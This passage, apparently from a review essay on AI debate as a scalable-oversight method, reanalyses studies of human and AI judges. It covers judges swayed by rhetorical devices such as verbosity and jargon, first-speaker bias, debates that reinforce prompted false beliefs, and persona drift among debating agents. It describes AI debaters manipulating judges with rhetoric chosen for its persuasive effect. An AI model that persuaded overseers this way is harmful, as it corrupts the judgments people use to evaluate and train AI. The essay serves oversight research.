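With two options, an accuracy of 51% also means that the debates barely helped people find the culprit. Human judges have done better in other studies, reaching 84% after debates between human experts in the study by Michael and colleagues and improving from 41.3% to 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the 51% is that the judges couldn't read the story and could only compare two accounts of it. Irving and Askell had warned that debate is useless when the judge has nothing to check, and gave the example of arguing over a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Presentation probably matters more when judges can't tell who is right, so the shift might be smaller where they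 can verify quotations.

### The first speaker's advantage

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. The Brown researchers attribute this gap to speaking order and write that balancing the order removed any confounding.

Speaking order was balanced across the stories, though, not within each one. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and always second in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first two stories, and 29% and 51% in the other two. The gap could come from the speaking order, or from the debates in the first two stories making the culprit easier to spot. Even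 if order had no effect and the researchers had randomly assigned two stories to each order, the culprit's accuser would have spoken first in both of the easiest stories one time in six. The reported p-value, below .001, doesn't account for this because it was calculated as if the judges were independent.

Neither the main regression nor the test for order includes a term for the story. This matters little for the devices, because each story had the same number of debates with the device on each side, so any tendency of a story to favor one side largely cancels out. But the confidence interval reflects only chance variation in who took part, and four other stories might have given a different shift.

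Two checks make a real order effect more plausible. First, the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were no easier than the other two. Readers on the website that hosts the full stories had voted on each suspect's guilt. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories (68% on average) and 58% and 86% in the second (72%). Second, the researchers had six AI models judge the plain debates. The models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. If the first speakers simply had better material, the models should have favoured them too.

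Neither check is decisive, because the judges read debates rather than stories, and 24 AI verdicts on four texts are very few. Running each debate in both speaking orders, with the speeches rewritten to fit, would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the story.

Older research on people doesn't settle whether speaking first or last is an advantage. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many studies found the first speaker more persuasive, others found the last more persuasive, and some found no difference. Miller and Campbell rearranged a court transcript so that all of one side's case came before the other's. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, neither position had an advantage when people heard both cases and judged immediately, roughly as the Brown participants did. Order mattered only when there were delays. Expectations may also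 matter. *Inferring the importance of arguments* proposes that people give most weight to whichever position they expect a speaker to use for important points.

If people favour the first speaker, their bias is the opposite of that found in several AI judges, which leaned towards the last speaker or the party listed second. A protocol that corrected for an AI judge's lean by favouring the first side would then make the bias worse with a human judge. Testing both orders works with either kind of judge.

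### Screening by AI judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to the same six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 64 debates are therefore not a random sample, and an unscreened device would probably move people less than 8.6 points.

Training could also produce stronger devices. A debater trained on human verdicts would keep whatever works on people, whereas this screening kept what worked on at least one AI. The experiment can't show how likely that is, because the models were told to use the devices and weren't trained to win.

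Screening also makes the comparison between people and AI judges unreliable. The researchers preregistered such a comparison but left it out. A rough version using their published verdicts gives a shift of about 25 points for the six models, against 8.6 for people on the same measure. But the screening rule guarantees that at least one of the six verdicts moved in every debate, which alone produces a shift of 17 points. So people may be harder to sway than AI judges, or the gap may come from the selection. Screening with one group of models and testing on another would give a fairer comparison. The experiment does support the conclusion that speeches chosen for their effect on AI judges also swayed people to some degree.

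### An opponent who doesn't object

When the researchers gave one side a device, they left the other side's speeches unchanged. Even the rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opposing case rather than its actual wording, so no debater complained about jargon, named a fallacy or answered the extra argument in a verbose speech.

The paper concludes that rhetoric can sway people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opponent in this experiment had no opportunity to respond to the rhetoric, which seriously limits what the result means for debate. Irving and Askell listed pointing out the judge's biases among the moves open to a debater, and their hope that debate could work with biased judges depended on it. The Brown experiment measured how susceptible people are before that correction. A live opponent might cancel the effect, or might use a rhetorical device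 of its own.

The experiment also had no consultancy condition, in which the same device would appear in a single speech without an opponent. So it can't show whether debate makes people more or less susceptible to the device.

### Noticing the device

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% named the side that was using the device, and 11% identified the device. Verbosity was recognised most often, at 21%.

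The 88 people who correctly named the biased side had voted for it less often than the others, 48% compared with 63%. Noticing a device may protect against it, but the order of the questions could also explain the difference on its own. People were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and those who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Some of the 88 may also have guessed, since a little over half of the 164 people who reported bias named the right side.

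Recognising the device didn't make people more accurate. Those who correctly identified which side used it chose the correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. Ignoring a device helps only when it supports the wrong answer. Here it supported the correct answer half the time, so a judge who distrusted every speech that used it would reject some true ones.

Neither confidence nor experience protected judges from these devices. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. The odds of siding with the device rose by 19% for each step on a seven-point confidence scale, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance. Familiarity with a particular device made no difference to whether people followed it. People who considered themselves very familiar with detective stories did worse than those with little familiarity (42% against 58%), but this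 difference may be due to chance, since it was one of several such comparisons.

### Possible remedies

The Brown researchers suggest directing judges to the evidence. They read 242 explanations and found that people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Most of that gap comes from one story, *The Diamond Necklace*, where dents in the carpet reveal the thief and the figures were 85% and 25%. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, people who cited physical evidence did worse than the rest, 63% against 76%, and in the other two stories hardly anyone cited it. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help when the decisive clue is physical.

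It might not reduce the bias even then. People who relied on physical evidence sided with the device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation. Only people who looked for contradictions seemed to resist the device, with two of the eight siding with it. Their explanations all came from the same easy story. Asking judges to check each side for contradictions would be easy to try, but a result from eight people is far too little evidence to recommend it.

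The researchers also propose checklists and scoring criteria, which they say make different judges' decisions more alike. They draw on work by Guthrie and colleagues with courtroom judges. But judges who agree more closely can still share a bias, and nobody has tested a checklist on these debates. Set criteria didn't reliably help the AI judges in Soumik's tests.

Warnings might reduce the effect of presentation order. According to an article from Temple Law School, the legal scholar Lawson concluded in 1968 that the first presentation influences jurors, and cited a study suggesting that a warning could offset this. But a general warning about rhetoric could make people suspicious of both sides, since people in the Brown experiment often saw bias in plain debates.

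Another approach is to change what the judge has to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify, and reports a 12.9% average gain in judges' accuracy. Small factual points leave less room for framing, but this method would also need to be tested with each side using a device in turn.

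Irving and Askell hoped to select better judges. They took the idea from forecasting tournaments, in which some amateurs predicted world events more accurately than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Finding such "superjudges" requires many verdicts from each person. Participants in the Brown study gave one each, which is too few to identify good judges, though the results suggest that asking people about their own expertise won't find them.

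Irving and Askell also considered restricting how debaters may argue, for instance to calm, factual statements, but acknowledged that people might judge emotional debates better. Researchers could easily try a rule against jargon on the existing debates by having a model rewrite every speech in plain language before the judge reads it. That would do little about straw man arguments, which can misrepresent an opponent in plain words.

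## Does a debate correct the judge's prior beliefs or reinforce them?

A judge has no prior opinion about the culprit in an unfamiliar detective story, but may already hold a belief about vaccines or nuclear fusion before the debate begins. If that belief is false, the debater arguing for the right answer has to overcome it, while the opponent can build on it.

To find out which debater succeeds, researchers record the judge's answer before and after the debate. They do this separately for grounded judges (true belief) and erroneous judges (false belief). Let *g* be the share of right answers among grounded judges and *e* the share among erroneous judges. If the two groups are the same size, then

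average accuracy = (*g* + *e*)/2

share of answers that match the judge's belief = 50% + (*g* − *e*)/2

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two shares, *e* and *g*, while the belief's influence depends on the difference between them, so either can change without the other. A debate corrects false beliefs if *e* rises and *g* doesn't fall by as much. It reinforces beliefs if *g* rises and *e* falls. Both shares can also move towards 50%, for example if the judges start guessing at random. Their beliefs then matter less, even though they have learned nothing.

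The result also depends on how researchers group the judges. If they group judges by their first answer to the debated question, random switching looks like correction, because judges who began wrong can only improve and those who began right can only get worse. Grouping judges by a broader belief about the topic avoids this.

### Ten topics, a hundred questions

Carro and colleagues sorted their judges by such a broader belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exoplanets, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten questions on each. Each question pairs a true statement with a false one, and each statement fits a general belief about the topic. One question, for example, is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which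 constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should lean towards the false statement.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three turns of up to 100 words, both writing at the same time. Each copy had to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, and neither knew what the judge believed. Before reading the debate, the judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and they did both again afterward. Each human judge first chose between the two general beliefs, which determined their group, and judged only one debate.

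The questions have a weakness, which Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

### People moved towards the truth

| Human judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
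| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate narrowed the gap between grounded and erroneous judges from 42 points to 26 and raised average accuracy by 16 points, which is consistent with correcting prior beliefs. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. The overall gain is statistically significant (p = .028 after adjusting for the number of tests), but neither group's gain is significant on its own. Most erroneous judges still chose the wrong answer at the end.

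Consultancy barely changed the gap and slightly lowered accuracy. But it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did (58 to 68).

Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges. They found a significant gain in only one of the two conditions, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. The published counts allow a rough test. Final accuracy differs by nine points between the conditions, which could easily be chance in groups this small (p ≈ .24). The changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 36.

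That second comparison favours debate, but the debate group started ten points lower, before anyone had read anything. If some of its members had guessed badly at first, they would probably have improved even without the debate.

Another 232 people read debates before joining panels and answered again before any discussion began, so their results help show how much debate itself contributed. With them included, accuracy among the 324 people who read a debate rose from 28% to 44% for the erroneous judges and from 65% to 70% for the grounded ones. The average gain is about ten points instead of 16, so the 16-point headline figure probably overstates the benefit. The evidence that debate improved accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain, because 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

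Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which isn't a significant rise. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, since accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the debated question. But the 95% interval for that difference is −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have carried over only in part.

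### How a stable average can hide a growing bias

An AI judge such as Claude Sonnet 4 can already get many of the facts in these debates right. To create mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before all other input. They gave each debate to one judge with the true belief and one with the false belief.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
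|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, right | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Erroneous, right | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Average | 52.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| Gap, in points | 78 | 85 | 81 | 54 |
| Answers matching the assigned belief | 89.1% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 77.0% |

Each group of judges gave 198 verdicts on the debates. After reading the debates, the grounded judges had four more right answers than before, and the erroneous judges had ten fewer. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points (six right answers in 396), while the gap between the groups widened by about seven points (14 in 198). The judges' answers therefore followed their assigned beliefs more closely than before.

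The seven-point change could still be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from just below zero to 14. Other results make that less likely. When Claude answered a different question after the debate, the gap grew from 74 to 91 points. It also grew after the debates in every panel experiment, before the judges had talked to each other.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on the gap, but it didn't make Claude more accurate. The likely reason is that Claude deferred to the consultant, who was right half the time. If a judge was right in a share *a* of cases, and then adopts the consultant's answer in a share *d* of cases while keeping its own in the rest, its new accuracy is

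(1 − *d*)*a* + *d*/2

For grounded judges, a fall from 92% to 75% implies that *d* is about 40%. For erroneous judges, a rise from 11% to 21% implies about 26%. These figures don't prove deference, because random switching would produce the same ones. Separating the two would require checking how often judges switched to the consultant's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

Debate and consultancy ended with similar accuracy, and a direct test found no difference between them (p = 1.0). But debate amplified the bias from Claude's assigned belief, while consultancy reduced it and left the judge more easily swayed by whoever was speaking.

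### Other models with the same instructions

Claude's pattern isn't universal. Carro and colleagues gave seven other models the same kind of system prompt and had them judge the same debates.

| Judge | Grounded, right | Erroneous, right | Average | Change in gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% | +24 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% | −4 |
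| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% | −14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% | 53.1% → 51.3% | −18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% | 63.1% → 43.8% | +24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% | −21 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of correction among the AI judges, though it still got four in five questions wrong when assigned a false belief. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of reinforcement. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, so they contained information it could use. When it was assigned a belief, the debates moved its answers closer to that belief, whether true or false.

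A shrinking gap isn't enough to establish correction, because position bias can also shrink it. Llama and Gemma both strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Grounded Gemma judges were right 94.8% of the time when the true side came first and 29.3% when it came second. A judge that always picks the first argument is right about half the time whatever it believes, so position bias replaced the influence of the belief without improving the verdicts. Erroneous Qwen judges lost accuracy in both orders. Order had no reliable effect on Claude.

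The rule that each side must argue from a general belief may have encouraged the debates to reinforce judges' prior beliefs. In the debate on supersonic flight, the side with the true statement pointed to Concorde, which had carried passengers since 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That reply is logical for anyone who accepts its premise, and an erroneous judge's instructions included that premise.

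Before the debate, about 13% of answers from the erroneous Claude judges contradicted their assigned belief, perhaps because the link between the belief and the question wasn't obvious. The debate made the link explicit. Running the same questions without the rule would show how much of the effect depends on it.

### Is a prompted belief really a belief?

One objection to these results is that the AI judges were playing a part. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement about 85% of the time when it was not assigned a belief, so a Claude judge assigned a false belief would probably have chosen correctly without it. If such a judge becomes more consistent after a debate, the debate may have made it better at playing the part rather than more convinced.

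This is hard to resolve because the judge's prompt contains two instructions: to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, and to revise that perspective if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of their mixed results may reflect how each model balances these instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have given more weight to the second than GPT-5.2 did.

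Reported confidence doesn't show whether the judges believed what they were assigned or only acted it out, either. In all five proprietary models, judges with an assigned belief were less confident after the debate, even in groups that became more accurate. In the panel experiments, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted the assigned belief than in answers that didn't, so those assigned a false belief were less sure when they were right. A person who sincerely held a false belief might respond this way, but so might someone who had just stopped playing a role.

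Carro and colleagues also tried to change three small open models by altering their internal activity, using a technique they call persona capping. They recorded a model's activity while it answered questions as various characters, such as an astronomer or a person with a fear of flying, and calculated the direction in which that activity differed from the model's usual state. They then kept the activity from falling below a set level along that direction, so the model stayed in character without being told to hold a belief.

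This would have answered the objection well, but it didn't implant the beliefs reliably. Across the three models, only 58% of first answers matched the intended belief, compared with 76% for the system prompt. Capping barely produced the false belief in Llama and Qwen, and it damaged the model's knowledge in Gemma. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, by several of the same researchers, had already warned that there is no consensus on how to measure a model's beliefs, and these results show that implanting them is also hard.

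Prompted judges still matter in practice because developers routinely give AI judges instructions, which can contain false assumptions. The experiments show that some models will keep such an assumption throughout a debate that contradicts it, whether or not they "believe" it.

Concluding that people correct their beliefs and models don't is risky, because the human beliefs were much weaker. Participants had to choose one of two general statements about an unfamiliar topic, so some were probably guessing. Their general beliefs matched their first answers only 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with a prompted belief. A weak opinion about mirror molecules should be easier to correct than a firm instruction, so the difference may come from the strength of the belief rather than the kind of judge. A fairer comparison would use people who already hold strong views.

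### Strong views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 candidates and selected 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The consultant was also GPT-4o.

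| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The paper's abstract instead compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, which gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate.

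These results are encouraging for debate, but they are little evidence of whether it corrects false beliefs. The sceptics were only two points behind the mainstream judges at the start and two points behind at the end. Their general outlook hardly affected their answers, so there was almost no bias for debate to reduce.

The cloth-mask claim illustrates a possible reason. Someone who strongly supports masks might resist the true claim that homemade ones work poorly, while a sceptic might accept it readily. So holding a mainstream view of the pandemic doesn't make someone a grounded judge of every claim. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the two groups' performance, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = .13), and the groups were close to equal from the start.

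People's confidence in their first answer is a better test of how much they resist correction. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. The 62% figure comes from very few sessions, but the trend is consistent with firm beliefs being harder to change. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more from debate, by about four points, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

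Among highly confident judges who began with the wrong answer, 42% corrected it after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, though this difference may be due to chance. Debate's advantage came mostly from keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among highly confident judges who began with the right answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy.

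Rahman and colleagues also report data that help separate deference from random switching. When the consultant contradicted the judge's first answer, judges moved to the consultant's side 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. So they gave weight to the quality of the argument, but a single confident advocate could still talk half of them out of a right answer. Some switching was unrelated to persuasion, since 10% of judges abandoned their own answer even when the consultant correctly supported it.

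The 448 debate sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 different people would be. Each person also judged several claims and may have become better at spotting weak arguments with practice. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant a single debate.

### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues then built AI judges to imitate their participants. They gave GPT-4o a participant's age, gender, education, politics and type of home area, along with their beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of COVID-19.

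| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

GPT-4o was eight points more accurate when it was given a person's beliefs, which is odd because half of those beliefs were sceptical. The longer prompt may have changed how carefully the model read the debate. It is less likely that the personas reproduced the participants' thinking, because after debates a persona judge agreed with the person it imitated only 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%).

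Rahman and colleagues compare those figures with the 50% expected from coin tosses. That baseline is too low, because two judges who are usually right will often agree even if they share nothing else. With accuracies of about 78% and 70%, independent judges would agree around 61% of the time, so the personas account for at most five points of agreement. For GPT-4o without a persona, the same calculation gives 58%, ten points below the observed agreement. Personas did help in consultancy, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

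These judges are therefore a poor substitute for people in studying how human beliefs respond to debate. Their results also don't contradict those for Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues matched each prompted belief to the question under debate, so the belief directly implied an answer. Rahman and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with broad opinions about the pandemic, so it could still use its existing information about the particular claim.

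### What debate adds to judging alone

A judge without a strong opinion about the topic can still be biased, for example toward accepting any answer that looks competent. Whether debate corrects that bias depends partly on how much the judge can check alone.

Early results were mixed. In 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could not see the story reached up to 88% accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a broader comparison published the same year by Kenton and colleagues, found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than asking the judge directly, and sometimes worse. Much of debate's apparent value in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from passing hidden evidence to the judge.

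In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and producing the exact output grid. A stronger model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees, and both then argue their positions. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct.

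This is looser than a debate between assigned sides because the critic may agree with the proposer. The consultancy baseline is also fairer than usual because the consultant defends an answer it chose itself. In another condition, the judge sees the answer without any arguments.

Most proposed answers were right, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, such as "correct", the F1 score is

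F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *FP* the times it gave the verdict wrongly, and *FN* the times it should have given the verdict but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge can't do well by neglecting the rarer verdict.

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on this measure in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. One of these gains, for Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, fell to seven points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the other two pairings, debate made no detectable difference. The table below breaks down the judges' errors to show which way they leaned. In each cell, the first number is the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that were right but rejected.

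| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3% / 10.8% | 18.3% / 0.8% | 8.3% / 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0% / 21.0% | 27.7% / 2.5% | 18.5% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0% / 4.7% | 16.0% / 3.5% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0% / 3.7% | 13.5% / 4.6% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
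| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3% / 13.8% | 13.3% / 10.3% | 14.9% / 7.5% |

On the puzzles, consultancy made both judges more likely to accept an answer. They rejected far fewer right answers but also accepted more wrong ones. Adding a critic removed much of this new bias toward accepting answers while keeping most of the benefit.

When Opus 4.5 was the judge, debate cut its total errors from 37% to 19% compared with seeing the answer alone, but it accepted slightly more wrong answers. About 40% of the proposed answers to these puzzles were wrong, so Opus 4.5 still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones after debate. This matters in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

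The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, shows the same trade-off. Its total errors fell only from 25% to 22%, while its slight bias towards rejecting answers became a clearer bias towards accepting them, which favours the proposer.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the judge's correct verdicts in the unsuccessful gpt-oss pairing, the share that involved checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. In one case the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

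By contrast, Qwen3.5-35B accepted a faulty program when given only the program, but rejected it after a critic identified the flaw. The judge worked through the criticism and built a test case that neither debater had tried. A single AI reviewer classified these behaviours and no human verified the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop in checking is large.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts, although they might still matter in training. A stronger judge also benefited less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge, the score when the judge saw only the answer rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to three.

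A similar difference in knowledge may explain why debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4 in the study by Carro and colleagues. Without an assigned belief, Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Claude Opus 4.5 could add little, whereas people had much more to learn. They offer this explanation tentatively because they didn't vary the difference in knowledge while holding the judge's beliefs fixed.

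## Do debaters bring biases from their own training into the debate?

Two copies of one model can argue opposite sides of a question, but both learned from the same text and the same human ratings. If that training contained many good arguments for one answer and few for the other, the copy defending the second answer has fewer to draw on. It may also hedge, concede points it could have contested, or refuse to argue its side. The verdict then partly reflects the model's training.

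A model can argue one side better than the other while staying on its assigned side. It can also drift, moving over several turns from its assigned side towards its default view, the position it expresses when nobody assigns it one. An instruction never to concede may stop the drift, but it won't make the model argue its weaker side any better.

### Simulated partisans

The early evidence concerns how agents' stated views drift during a conversation. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had language models play American Republicans and Democrats discussing gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The agents weren't told to win and no judge picked a winner, so these were conversations rather than judged debates. The model wrote 40 life stories for each party. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an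 American", represented the model's default view. Every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the conversation and after each round, without seeing the others' ratings.

With GPT-3.5, the default agent kept its position and the partisan agents moved towards it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republican agents gave up much of their position. On illegal immigration it leaned towards neither party, and both partisan agents moved towards the middle. They moved most in the first round.

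The partisans still drifted when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the third, default agent, so they were not simply yielding to it. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate when they talked only to each other. Compromise is a poor explanation for that, since the two had little to compromise on.

To test whether the model's default view was the cause, the researchers changed it. They asked a Republican agent built on the open model Mistral 7B 100 political questions, 20 times each, and trained the model to predict the 2,000 answers. Then they repeated the conversations with the original life stories. The agents' attitudes, including the Democrats', moved in the Republican direction. Training on a Democrat's answers moved attitudes the other way or left them almost unchanged.

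The table gives the default agent's final rating of how much of a problem racism is, and the model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The last row adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, here the Republican's over the Democrat's.

| Training towards a Republican view | Racism rating, 0–10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 59.0% |
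| Text prediction, fewest weights trained | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Text prediction, most weights trained | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Text prediction, then DPO | 0.4 | 57.0% |

This is good evidence that a persona prompt doesn't override the model's leaning, because the attitudes changed while the prompts stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that attitudes drift during the conversation, because a model trained on Republican answers may play every character as more Republican from the first sentence.

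### Other models, genders and speaking orders

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran similar conversations with Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5. They had Mistral 7B score each statement from 1 to 7 instead of asking the agents for their attitudes. Republican agents generally moved towards the neutral agent, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed near their starting points. There were exceptions, such as the baseline conversations about gun control, in which the Republican agent began fairly agreeable and became more opposed.

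The size of the problem depended on the model. DeepSeek R1 was the worst at keeping to its Republican persona, even in interviews before the conversations, and Gemma's neutral agent often took a side. When Bandaru and colleagues used different models in the same conversation, the neutral agent didn't move towards the partisan running on the same model as it, so sharing a model doesn't seem to explain the drift.

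The researchers also tried all six speaking orders. Early statements leaned towards the party of whoever spoke first, but by the closing remarks the order made little difference. The order could still matter in a short debate, which may end before the early lean fades.

Assigned gender had less consistent effects. When the agents knew each other's gender, female Republicans took positions that were on average 0.32 points more conservative than those of male Republicans on the seven-point scale, but they became more liberal when talking to two men. Female Democrats also became more liberal when talking to two men, on most topics. These results come from one model, with ten runs per set-up and many comparisons, so some may be due to chance. Debaters don't need a gender, so the problem can be avoided by not assigning one.

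Two findings complicate the idea that agents always return to a default view. As in the 2024 study, pairs of agents from the same party didn't become more extreme on their own, but on some topics they did once a neutral agent joined them. And when agents knew they were giving a closing statement, the Republican agents moved sharply to the left. Bandaru and colleagues read this as a return to views that dominate the training data. But the agents were told that the closing statement should reflect any shift in opinion, and that instruction may itself have prompted one.

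### Drift in 2026 models

Neither study checked whether agents would have changed their answers without any conversation. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) added that control. Ten agents built on the same model discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answered six survey questions after each round. Each agent's answers placed it on a scale from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (in favour).

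When the personas were firmly committed to a side, no agent in any of the five models tested changed sides without discussion, but agents in some models did after discussion. The table shows the spread of the agents' final positions, measured by standard deviation.

| Model | Spread after discussion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 |
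| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 |

Without discussion, the spread was 0.58 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.41 for Claude Opus 5. Four in ten Opus agents ended the discussion on the opposite side from the one they were given. The older GPT-4.1 held its positions much better, so newer models aren't necessarily more reliable advocates.

When the personas were less committed, however, the spread among Opus agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without their hearing from anyone else, and discussion made no real difference (0.16). GPT-4.1 agents with these personas moved further apart when left alone. The results therefore depend heavily on how firmly the prompt commits an agent to a side, and some of what looks like persuasion may be agents drifting from a position that the prompt assigned only weakly.

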